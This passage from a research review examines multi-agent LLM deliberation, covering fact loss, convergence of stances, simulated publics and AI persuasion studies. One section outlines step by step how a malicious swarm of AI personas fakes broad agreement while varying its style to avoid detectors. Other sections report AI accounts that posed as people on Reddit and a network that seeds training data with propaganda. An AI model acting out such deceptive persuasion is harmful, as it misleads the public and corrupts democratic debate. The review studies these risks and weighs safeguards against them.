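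| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 78.3% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 70.9% |

The groups lost between 22% and 73% of the critical facts, even though agents were prompted to keep their facts as far as possible. In a control to test how much of this loss depends on the other agents, GPT-4.1 agents rewrote their own posts for three rounds without reading any others. They lost 19.2% of the critical facts in the news stories, compared with 67.8% in full discussion.

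An agent that has to answer several posts in a single paragraph has less room for its own evidence, so the agents may have left facts out without being persuaded to discard them. GPT-4.1, which lost the most, also tends to write briefly. Its summaries of news articles averaged 87 words, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini.

The agents also had no notes to refer to once the discussion began. Each saw only its own last post and those of its neighbors, so a fact that disappeared from every post was very unlikely to return. Agents that kept their original list of facts might lose far fewer of them.

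Wan and colleagues also report losses of about 60% to 85% for individual agents, but their measure also records a loss when an agent adds facts from other agents. It divides the number of facts that appear in both an agent's assigned list and its latest post by the number that appear in either. An agent that keeps all six of its facts and adds six from others therefore scores 6/12, or 50%.

### What the remaining facts support

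The facts that survived were more general than those that disappeared. On a scale from 1 (specific detail) to 5 (highly abstract), the surviving facts averaged 2.73 and the lost ones 2.33.

GPT-5 then judged whether someone who saw only the surviving facts would seriously misunderstand the issue. It judged that they would in 31% of ethics cases and 34% of news stories after one round, and in 65% and 58% after three rounds. When the person saw only the facts that every agent still mentioned, the figure was about 90% or higher from the first round on. This last result is weak evidence that discussion lost facts, because the agents started with different facts and never had many in common.

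Wan and colleagues tested whether the loss of facts affects decisions, using disputes that people agreed on and that a single model judged correctly from the full text. Groups of agents got 19.2% of them wrong. Missing facts are a plausible cause, but agents in DelibTrace also start with partial information and an assigned answer, which could mislead a group even if no agent dropped a fact.

### How stances narrow

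DelibTrace measures the variety of stances with entropy:

H = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the share of agents giving each answer. With natural logarithms, entropy is 0.69 when the agents split evenly between yes and no, 0.56 when they split three to one, and 0 when they all agree. In GPT-4.1's groups, it fell steadily over the three rounds.

The final majority matched the answer the model gave on its own in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, network and type of issue. Wan and colleagues attribute this to a pull toward the model's prior opinion. But the model had read the full background before answering alone, so its answer and the group's may both reflect the same evidence.

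Groups can lose facts even when their stances stay varied. When Wan and colleagues told agents to keep their original view unless the evidence against it was overwhelming, stances stayed much more varied, but the groups kept hardly any more facts.

Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen kept 59.8% of the critical facts in the news stories, while groups of three GPT versions kept 35.7%. Most of this advantage seems to come from including two models that lose fewer facts, not from the mixture, because GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen averaged 56.2% when each discussed only with copies of itself.

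In another test, one agent received a false version of a news story and argued against the others. The false claim appeared in 58.9% of the final group outputs, although GPT-4.1 recognized every such claim as false when given the original article. Only 12.6% of groups that picked up the claim early had dropped it by the end. The paper also reports that the misinformed agent reduced the share of critical facts surviving discussion from 46.5% to 19.3%. But the 46.5% figure is for ethics cases, and the matching figure for news is 32.2%, so the real drop is probably smaller.

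### Comparing agents with citizens' assemblies

DelibTrace has no human groups for comparison. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, a 2026 benchmark, compares agents with people who took part in citizens' assemblies on 12 topics, including climate policy and health care. Flechtner (2026) describes the same data in more detail in *The Deliberative Deficit*.

The benchmark consists of 1,980 runs with five agents each, on models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The survey asked agents to rate a list of considerations and rank several policies. In 1,320 of the runs, the agents had a two-round discussion. In the other 660, they answered the survey twice without any discussion.

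| Measure | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse quality, from 0 to 4 | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Diversity before discussion | 18.8 | 6.5–6.6 |
| Diversity after discussion | 17.6 | 6.8–6.9 |
| Gain in consistency | 0.099 | 0.029 |

An automated scorer rated discourse quality from features such as justification and respect. Jang and colleagues found that agents score well on these features even when they talk only to themselves. The human score also comes from a different event, a European deliberative poll, so the two groups weren't discussing the same topics.

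The researchers measured diversity as the average distance between pairs of participants, treating each participant's survey answers as a list of numbers. Agents started at about a third of the human value. Most groups consisted of five copies of one model with the same instructions and no personas, so this distance probably reflects random variation in the answers more than different viewpoints. Groups that mixed different models reached an average distance of about 9.5.

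The last row shows the change in the Deliberative Reason Index. It measures whether participants who agree on the considerations also agree on the policies to the same degree:

index = 1 − 2 × average of |correlation of ratings − correlation of rankings|

If two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.6 and their policy rankings have a correlation of 0.2, the gap is 0.4 and their index is 0.2. People who disagree can still score well if they disagree about policy to a similar degree as they disagree about the considerations.

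The agents' gain of 0.029 came from runs whose prompt explained how to deliberate well. With only a basic prompt, the gain was smaller and might have been zero. The gain was largest, at about 0.24, for a concrete question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The index fell for Swiss health care reform and a policy on begging in Uppsala, Sweden.

### Why diversity fell in some studies and rose in another

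People's answers moved closer together in the assemblies, while the agents' answers moved slightly further apart. Other studies found that discussion makes agents more alike, but they started with different groups and measured different things, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

| | Starting point | Measure | Change during discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Agents assigned yes or no | Yes-or-no answer in each post | Entropy fell |
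| Fadel and colleagues | 12 agents assigned to each side, one neutral | Stance on one question, in seven steps | Variance fell from 0.57 to 0.11 |
| *Can LLMs deliberate?* | No assigned views | Answers to a whole survey | Distance rose from about 6.5 to 6.8 or 6.9 |

Agents that researchers have told to disagree can lose that disagreement during discussion, but when agents start out almost identical, small differences can build up as they talk. In the transcripts Flechtner describes, agents mostly developed different aspects of a shared position and seldom defended incompatible ones. Even after these differences grew, the distance between agents was only about 39% of that between people.

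The measures can also move in opposite directions within one group. If two agents both come to support a carbon tax, their yes-or-no answers no longer differ. But the distance between their survey answers may have grown if one now cares mainly about revenue and the other about emissions.

In a small follow-up, the researchers gave agents more varied starting views. They sorted real assembly members into five clusters by how they rated the considerations, wrote a persona for each cluster, and put one agent with each persona in every group. Diversity before discussion rose to 27.7, well above the human level. During discussion, the agents' agreement on the considerations increased by 0.066, close to the human increase of 0.077, so they did converge once they had different views. Their agreement on policies didn't change, while among people it rose by 0.104.

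Flechtner concludes that agents, unlike people, adjust their values to fit their preferred policies. A simpler explanation may be that the agents' policy rankings stayed the same because the personas in the prompts fixed them. Each persona had to describe which policies it would support or oppose, and the agents had instructions to "adopt this viewpoint consistently". The follow-up also covered only 60 discussions on three topics.

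### Separating the process from the outcome

One group may reach a conclusion by weighing each member's arguments, while another reaches the same conclusion by copying its most insistent speaker. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) developed measures at Virginia Tech to tell such discussions apart.

The starting criteria come from political theory and economics. Participants should be open to changing their minds, respond to one another, and have similar chances to influence the result. Disagreement should last long enough for the group to examine it. By the end, no agent should change its final stance on seeing the others', and agents should be more satisfied than before the discussion.

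Four measures describe the process. Agents report their stances on a scale from −2 to +2, and an AI judge rates the reasoning in each message, so that poorly reasoned changes in stance count for less.

| Measure | What raises the score | Failure it should detect | Drop when researchers caused that failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Well-reasoned changes of stance | Dogmatism | 81% |
| Responsiveness | Moves toward the other agents' previous average | Agents ignoring one another | 79% |
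| Equality of influence | Agents moving toward the earlier stances of several others, not just one | Domination | 83% |
| Balance | Disagreement that shrinks gradually | Premature agreement | 76% |

For balance, the formula is

(1 − largest drop in one round / total drop) × (1 − reversals / (rounds − 2))

where a drop is a fall in the standard deviation of the stances, and a reversal is a switch between falling and rising. If the spread goes from 1.6 to 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, the largest drop is a third of the total and balance is 0.67. If it falls from 1.6 to 0.4 at once and stays there, balance is 0.

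To test the measures, Pitre and colleagues told agents to misbehave in specific ways. Each score fell most under the failure it was meant to detect. No score is specific to imitation, but when agents agreed without evidence, the engagement score fell by 64% and the others by 31% to 42%. Detecting imitation therefore depends heavily on whether the AI judge can recognize poor reasons.

The measures don't isolate influence, because agents that all drift toward the model's default opinion also move closer to one another and count as responsive.

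Groups with better outcomes sometimes had a worse discussion process. In political debates, groups running on a single model had more stable outcomes than mixed groups (0.94 versus 0.78) and more satisfied agents (0.56 versus 0.35). But the single-model groups, which agreed more easily, scored lower on balance (0.12 versus 0.20), so they had examined their differences less gradually.

Pitre and colleagues also asked people which of two debates was better. The average of the process measures predicted their choice in 70% to 75% of pairs, compared with 51% to 57% for whether the group had reached consensus. Part of this success arose because the researchers asked people to consider engagement, responsiveness and fair influence, the same qualities the measures score. The study also used only 60 pairs per topic area, and its models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-14B) are now several generations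 old.

### Measuring and delaying the loss of independence

Fadel and colleagues define the loss of independence as a fall in the variance of stances beyond what the same agents lose alone:

loss from interaction = variance when alone − variance in the group

In the tenth round, this difference averaged 0.21. In 21 of 108 group runs, every agent finished at the same extreme of the scale. When the variance is zero, as in these runs, asking the whole group reveals no more than asking one agent.

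This measures spread but doesn't give an effective number of independent agents. Agents with no independent evidence can still differ widely because their prompts assigned them opposite sides. The measure is more useful for detecting lost disagreement than for deciding how much to trust the disagreement that remains.

The researchers tested three ways to slow the loss by changing what agents read and how they respond:

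- Private Anchor asks each agent for a private reply as well as a public one, and tells it to rely mostly on its own view when it writes for the group.
- Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate removes names, merges repeated arguments and brings back recent arguments from a side that has almost vanished. Each agent answers twice, with the two sides in opposite orders, and may change its stance only if both answers move in the same direction. Agents that haven't moved for two rounds also read a devil's advocate.
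- Role-Grounding Reasoning makes each agent begin with an observation from its own role, such as nurse or accountant, and forbids it to treat agreement as a reason.

| | No strategy | Private Anchor | Order-Balanced Debate | Role-Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average variance in round 10 | 0.113 | 0.179 | 0.226 | 0.187 |
| Average round by which half the variance was gone | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
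| Runs that never lost half, of 108 | 3 | 19 | 17 | 24 |
| Runs classed as unanimous or one-sided, of 108 | 53 | 46 | 5 | 47 |

Under each of the three strategies, groups took about one round longer on average to lose half their variance. This average excludes runs that never lost half, so it somewhat understates the benefit. Still, under every strategy, most groups had lost half their variance by the end of the discussion.

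Order-Balanced Debate kept the most variety and nearly eliminated one-sided endings. Its rules explain part of this result. An agent may change its stance only when two answers agree, and then only by the smaller of the two changes, so it will move less whatever the arguments are. The same model measured the stances and determined which changes were allowed.

Role-Grounding made agents sound more distinctive but didn't clearly make them disagree more. A classifier could identify an agent's role from its text 74% of the time, up from 18%, but the runs where its accuracy rose most didn't reliably keep more variance.

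Timing may matter more than the choice of strategy. Without any intervention, 62% to 69% of a group's total loss occurred by the second round, after the agents had read one another just once. Fadel and colleagues therefore recommend collecting each agent's judgment before the discussion starts.

### When disagreement has a cost

Fadel and colleagues chose questions without a correct answer, so they could treat a drop in disagreement as a loss. If a question has a correct answer, preserving disagreement can mean leaving some agents wrong. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of three different models more than a better way of combining their separate answers did. An agent that answered alone afterward kept the improvement. Groups of three copies of one model didn't show these gains.

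Batra and colleagues built each group from copies of one model and found a much smaller benefit. Debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point over the initial majority vote in Qwen and Gemma, but produced no clear gain in Llama. In all three, it also raised the share of questions on which every agent gave the same wrong answer. A group can thus become slightly more accurate while its remaining errors become harder to notice, because no agent disagrees.

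Siding with the minority is a risky remedy. In an experiment in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, a language model read the whole debate and could overrule the majority. Only 42.7% of its interventions were correct, and overall accuracy fell by 1.37 percentage points. A more cautious, specially trained system could overrule majorities safely. The underlying difficulty, according to *Minority Sentinel* (2026), is telling whether a debate has exposed a mistaken majority or silenced a correct minority.

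Pitre and colleagues' results on exam questions also suggest that more deliberation isn't always better. Across all the questions, accuracy rose with several of the process measures at first, then leveled off or fell. When the initial majority was wrong, though, groups with high process scores ended with the right answer in 74% of cases, compared with 40% for groups with low scores. Part of this gap comes from how the groups were scored, because recovering from an error requires changing answers, which raises the engagement score.

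One way to reduce these losses is to keep a record of the disagreement while letting the agents resolve it. If five agents start split three to two and later agree, their initial answers still show that the question was difficult. Fadel and colleagues suggest counting only these initial answers as votes and treating later rounds as a source of arguments. Wan and colleagues propose a shared ledger of facts that agents must consult before they agree, but haven't tested it. A ledger might work better than telling agents to resist persuasion, since the stubborn agents in their experiment kept their stances but still lost most of the same facts.

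## How agent discussions could affect what people believe

A discussion among agents can change people's beliefs only if its results reach them, which can happen in three ways. A person may read a simulated debate to think a question through, an institution may treat a simulated public as evidence of what real people want, or an operator may run many personas on social media to make one message look like a widely shared opinion.

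Researchers have tested simulated debates and simulated focus groups on people, but the studies are small. The large experiments involve one AI talking to one person. Claims about simulated polls and faked agreement are based mostly on how agents behave and on earlier research into social influence.

### Reading a simulated debate

*Argumentative Experience* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tracked the eye movements of 40 university students as they explored eight topics, including abortion and universal basic income. For four topics, the students used a search engine that lists arguments for and against in two columns. For the other four, they watched GPT-4 personas debate. Each persona had a profession and a background, read the whole debate so far and added up to 200 words per round. Students could edit the personas, replace them or start another round.

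The researchers wanted to know whether the debate reduces confirmation bias, people's tendency to favor information that supports what they already believe. They measured attention as

attention to opposing arguments = O / (O + A)

where O is the viewing time per persona that disagrees with the reader, and A is the viewing time per persona that agrees, both adjusted for the length of the text. Suppose a reader spends 60 seconds on three personas that agree with her and 30 seconds on one that doesn't. Then O is 30, A is 20 and the score is 0.6, which counts as favoring the opposing side even though she spent two-thirds of her time on arguments she already accepted.

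The study measured belief change by multiplying how far a student moved from their original side by their average confidence before and after the debate. A student who kept the same position but became much less sure of it would score zero, so the measure misses one likely effect of a good debate.

An earlier version of the paper reported that the debates reduced confirmation bias and weakened students' commitment to their initial beliefs more than the search engine did. After a complete reanalysis, the revised version reports that the debates buffered some bias, but it reports no significant shift away from prior beliefs or towards opposing arguments.

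Simulated debates may still affect readers. The search engine presented both sides, so the debate had to outperform a tool designed to reduce the same bias. With only 40 students, the study could also have missed a modest effect. Because the two systems differed in their text, layout and interactivity, even a clear difference wouldn't have shown that the personas' replies to one another caused it.

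A debate may help more when a question has a correct answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after an AI debate than after consulting a single AI advisor, even if they had strong prior beliefs. A single advisor can argue for a false claim unopposed, but in a debate the other side can point out the error. A debate on abortion can't help readers in the same way, because the question has no agreed answer.

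### Messages from simulated focus groups

Personas can also influence people who never see them, by helping someone write a more appealing message. Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Plurals* with a software library for building groups of agents. They based their personas on respondents to the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters. Twenty people from the target audience then compared pairs of texts without knowing which came from the simulated focus group.

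| Text | What the personas did | Compared with | Focus-group version chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panel company, for conservatives | Ten conservatives said what they would want | Text from a single prompt | 88% |
| Charter school, for liberal parents | Three liberal parents criticized a draft | Text from a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning | 69% |
| Homeless shelter, for liberals | Three liberals suggested changes to a draft | Text from a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning | 66% |

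In pilot tests, a model asked directly to appeal to conservatives wrote clichés, such as a solar company founded by a veteran. When the researchers asked individual conservative personas what they wanted, few of the answers were ideological. Using personas seems to have led the model to practical concerns that a political label alone didn't suggest.

However, the personas answered separately and never talked to one another. Another agent used their answers to write the final text. The experiments therefore show that collecting several simulated viewpoints can help a writer, but not that deliberation adds anything. In the charter school and shelter tests, the focus-group version also had the benefit of criticism and a second draft, and critics without personas might have helped just as much.

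The participants chose the text they found more compelling, which doesn't mean it changed their opinion of charter schools or shelters. But a more appealing message is useful to anyone who wants to persuade people, whether for a charity or a propaganda campaign. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested a safeguard in which a moderating agent refuses tasks that conflict with its assigned values. The agent decided correctly in 91% of cases, but because the user chooses those values, the safeguard wouldn't stop someone who wants to mislead people.

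In one version of the debates with people in *Tailored Truths* (2025), three agents privately discussed the best reply at each stage. The person heard only one speaker, so this design tests whether discussion improves an argument, not whether several voices are more convincing than one.

### Simulated publics as evidence of opinion

A city planning a homeless shelter could use a simulated public to find objections it has overlooked or to estimate how many residents would object. The first use is easier to defend. If the simulation produces a concern about where people will queue in the evening, planners can check the design for that problem even if they don't know how many residents share the concern.

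Ashkinaze and colleagues similarly distinguish using personas as tools for human decisions from using them to replace people, which would require much greater fidelity. Even as tools, personas can mislead by omission, because the model may not raise an objection that matters to real residents. Since agents drop facts as they converge, planners should collect objections before the discussion as well as after.

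An estimate of public support is much harder to check, because checking it requires the survey the simulation was supposed to replace. Where such surveys existed, as in the Korean studies, the agents' opinions often differed greatly from the public's.

Agents also have trouble predicting how people change their minds. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared agents with people who gave their opinions before and after reading comments on a topic. Researchers gave each agent one participant's starting opinion, familiarity with the topic, demographics and personality, then showed it the same comments. On average, the people moved slightly towards more balanced positions. The agents struggled to reproduce the participants' responses, even though they had the starting opinions, which a pollster would normally have to estimate.

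*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models with people on real examples of one-round persuasion. All the models agreed only slightly with the human labels on whether an argument had changed someone's belief. Asking a model to play that person instead of an outside observer changed the kinds of mistakes it made.

Similar errors could mislead an institution that tests its messages on simulated readers. In one experiment in *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), a model replaced emotive words in news articles with milder synonyms, but this didn't detectably change conservative readers' trust in the articles or their willingness to engage with the other side. A second experiment with people had more mixed results, and the models overestimated how well their own edits worked.

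These studies show that simulated opinion can be wrong, but none tests whether a wrong result changes an institution's decision. A wrong result plausibly could, because a percentage looks precise and an official may have no other figure to compare it with. If the institution publishes the figure, residents may also mistake it for a poll and adjust their idea of what their neighbors think. To test the effect on officials, researchers could give them the same proposal with a simulated poll, a real poll or no poll, and compare their decisions.

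### How a swarm could fake agreement

In a synthetic deliberation, the user knows the speakers are simulated. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) is about personas that pretend to be people. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals while varying their style, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

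Their argument about false agreement has several steps:

1. An operator uses agents to run thousands of accounts, each with its own history and way of writing.
2. The accounts join communities that have little contact with one another, and introduce the same claim in terms that suit each community.
3. They like and repeat one another's posts, so the claim appears popular. Because their wording and timing vary, detectors that look for near-identical behavior may miss them.
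4. People see apparently unrelated accounts agreeing and infer that the claim has broad support.
5. Some people adopt the claim or repeat it, which gives it real support as well.

The fourth step exploits people's sensible habit of treating agreement among independent people as good evidence. Accounts that one operator controls amount to a single source, as do agents that always make the same mistakes. When people mistake the operator's accounts for independent sources, the operator gains credibility without offering a better argument.

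The agents in a swarm don't have to persuade one another, since the operator can assign the conclusion. The argument therefore depends on how human readers react, rather than on the relayed influence in simulated networks. For those reactions, Schroeder and colleagues draw on research about social influence, not on an experiment with a swarm. They expect the harms mainly where platforms reward coordinated posting and do little to verify its source.

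### Documented cases

Some past operations used parts of this design. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, human operators ran the false accounts. According to research that Schroeder and colleagues cite, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and the campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI could remove the cost and speed limits on such campaigns, although cheaper posts don't guarantee a wider audience.

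Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes influence operations that used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These attempts to fake agreement apparently failed. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on such operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that opposed US chip export controls, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind.

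In a covert experiment on Reddit, researchers in Zurich used GPT-4o to argue with users of r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reports that the accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. Some posed as people such as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The case shows that AI accounts with invented identities can persuade people who don't know they are talking to an AI. But these people had asked for counterarguments, and the accounts didn't need to create the appearance of a majority.

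The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the sites exist mainly for the programs that collect training text for language models. If a model learns the articles' claims and repeats them, people may encounter them through an assistant without visiting the sites. A simulated public built on that model could repeat them too.

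None of these cases combines coordinated AI personas, a false impression of broad agreement and a measured change in people's opinions. An experiment could test that combination by showing people the same arguments from one account, from five apparently separate accounts, or from five accounts labeled as having one operator. The difference between the last two groups would show how much of the effect comes from people believing the accounts are independent.

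### One AI talking to one person

Experiments with a single AI give some idea of how much opinions can move. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analyzed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The table shows effects relative to a nonpolitical chat with an AI.

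| Human persuaders | Change in rating | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

When participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, the AI also increased donations more than canvassers did, by 21 pence on average compared with about 7 pence.

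Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplied. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

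When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

These figures aren't a strict upper or lower limit on how persuasive a group of personas could be. A balanced simulated debate that people only read would probably move them less than Hackenburg's persuaders did, because the effects of the opposing sides may partly cancel out and readers can't ask questions. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) summarizes a British study of more than 42,000 people in which conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single written messages.

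A swarm of AI agents might persuade people more than a single agent, because all its members can argue for one side and appear to agree independently. It could also divide a long list of claims among many short posts. But people would have to read enough of those posts, and the experiment with shorter replies suggests that a few brief messages would lose much of the AI's advantage. Hackenburg's participants met one persuader at a time, so we can't tell from the results how much apparent agreement would add.

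### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

A change of opinion isn't necessarily harmful, since people may have learned something. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) therefore compares the influence of chatbots with that of deliberative polls. In these polls, a representative sample of citizens receives balanced information, discusses the issue in small groups and questions experts. The organizers survey the participants before and after.

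The researchers assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six models and one of 12 topics. The topics covered 65 policy proposals. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with their model, and the rest talked about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone.

Proposals that gained support in the earlier deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chats. This pattern did not appear among people who had talked about travel, so it probably came from discussing the issues. About 44% of people who discussed their assigned topic said the conversation had changed their views.

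The association concerns average changes, but deliberation also affects how far apart people's opinions are. In the polls, opinions moved closer together and the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed. After the chats, opinions were slightly more spread out, though the increase wasn't clearly larger than in the travel group, and the partisan gap hadn't narrowed. Hewitt and colleagues also note that a chatbot may produce the same change as deliberation in a very different way.

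The only groups in this comparison were human. Each participant in the new experiment talked to one chatbot, which had no assigned persona and no other agents to respond to. Researchers could extend the test by having people read simulated panels on the same 65 proposals and comparing the panels' effect with the effects of the chatbots and the original polls.

### The difficulty of getting attention

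Simon accepts that AI can persuade people but thinks getting their attention is harder. Researchers pay participants to read and reply, while a campaign has to compete with everything else on a person's phone. AI messages are almost free to produce, but Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

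Tadepalli describes a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. If everyone who replied moved by 12.9 points, as in Hackenburg's experiments, the average shift across all targeted voters would be only about 0.2 points, and it would fall to 0.03 if the effect faded as it did in the follow-up.

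Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet Democrats did about four points better than the polls predicted in key races. Many other things affect elections, and Republicans might have done worse without the ads. AI-generated ads also don't hold conversations, so we can't infer much from them about chatbots or swarms.

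Public reports of influence operations are also limited because they include only the operations that someone detected, so a swarm that passed for ordinary opinion might never appear in them. That possibility isn't evidence that such swarms exist. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the laboratory results, and places current AI's overall persuasiveness somewhere between that of an average person and that of an average professional.

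Simon and Tadepalli's argument about attention applies mainly to swarms and mass campaigns. Someone who opens a simulated debate has chosen to read it, and an official who commissions a simulated poll will probably study the result. These uses may reach fewer people, but a single misleading report could have a large effect if it changed a policy.

### Which safeguards fit which risk

| Safeguard | Simulated debate | Simulated poll | Faked agreement |
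|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling personas as simulated | Tells readers that the speakers aren't people | Prevents confusion with a survey | Depends on platforms, since operators won't do it |
| Recording why each agent changed its stance | Helps separate arguments from drift | Helps explain a result but can't show that it matches the public | Of little use unless investigators obtain the record |
| Comparing results with a human survey | Rarely needed | Tests the estimate directly | Doesn't apply |
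| Limiting how many accounts one person can run | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Raises the cost of inventing a crowd |

If a label reads only "These speakers are AI personas," readers may not know that all of them run on one model, and may still count five agreeing agents as five opinions. A better label would name the model, give its default answer and show each agent's stance before the discussion. Even with this label, the arguments may be just as persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated didn't reduce their effect.

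*Belief Engine* describes one way to record influence. The system extracts and stores arguments from a discussion, then updates each agent's stance with a fixed rule. The rule's settings control how strongly the agent responds to evidence and how firmly it holds its earlier view. Because the rule calculates the stance, the user can trace a change to particular arguments. An ordinary agent's own account of what persuaded it would be less reliable.

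Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms counter swarms by continuously looking for coordinated behavior and submitting their detectors to public audits. Platforms would then not have to decide which opinions are true. But real movements also coordinate, and false alarms could silence them. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2% of accounts belong to swarms, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. About 73% of the accounts it flags would then belong to real people. A warning label or a manual review would be a more proportionate response than automatic removal.

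Schroeder and colleagues also propose better evidence of who or what is behind an account. A cryptographic credential could let people prove that they are human without revealing their names. It would prevent faked agreement only if each person could have just one or a few, because a verified human can still post AI-written text. They warn that operators can hijack verified accounts, that many people lack identification and that requiring real names could endanger dissidents.

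Their proposed AI Influence Observatory would be a network of researchers and civil-society groups that collects evidence from several platforms and publishes verified incident reports. It could investigate swarms that no single platform sees in full. Its reports would also help settle the dispute with the skeptics if they recorded how many real people saw and answered the posts, as well as how many accounts the operator controlled.
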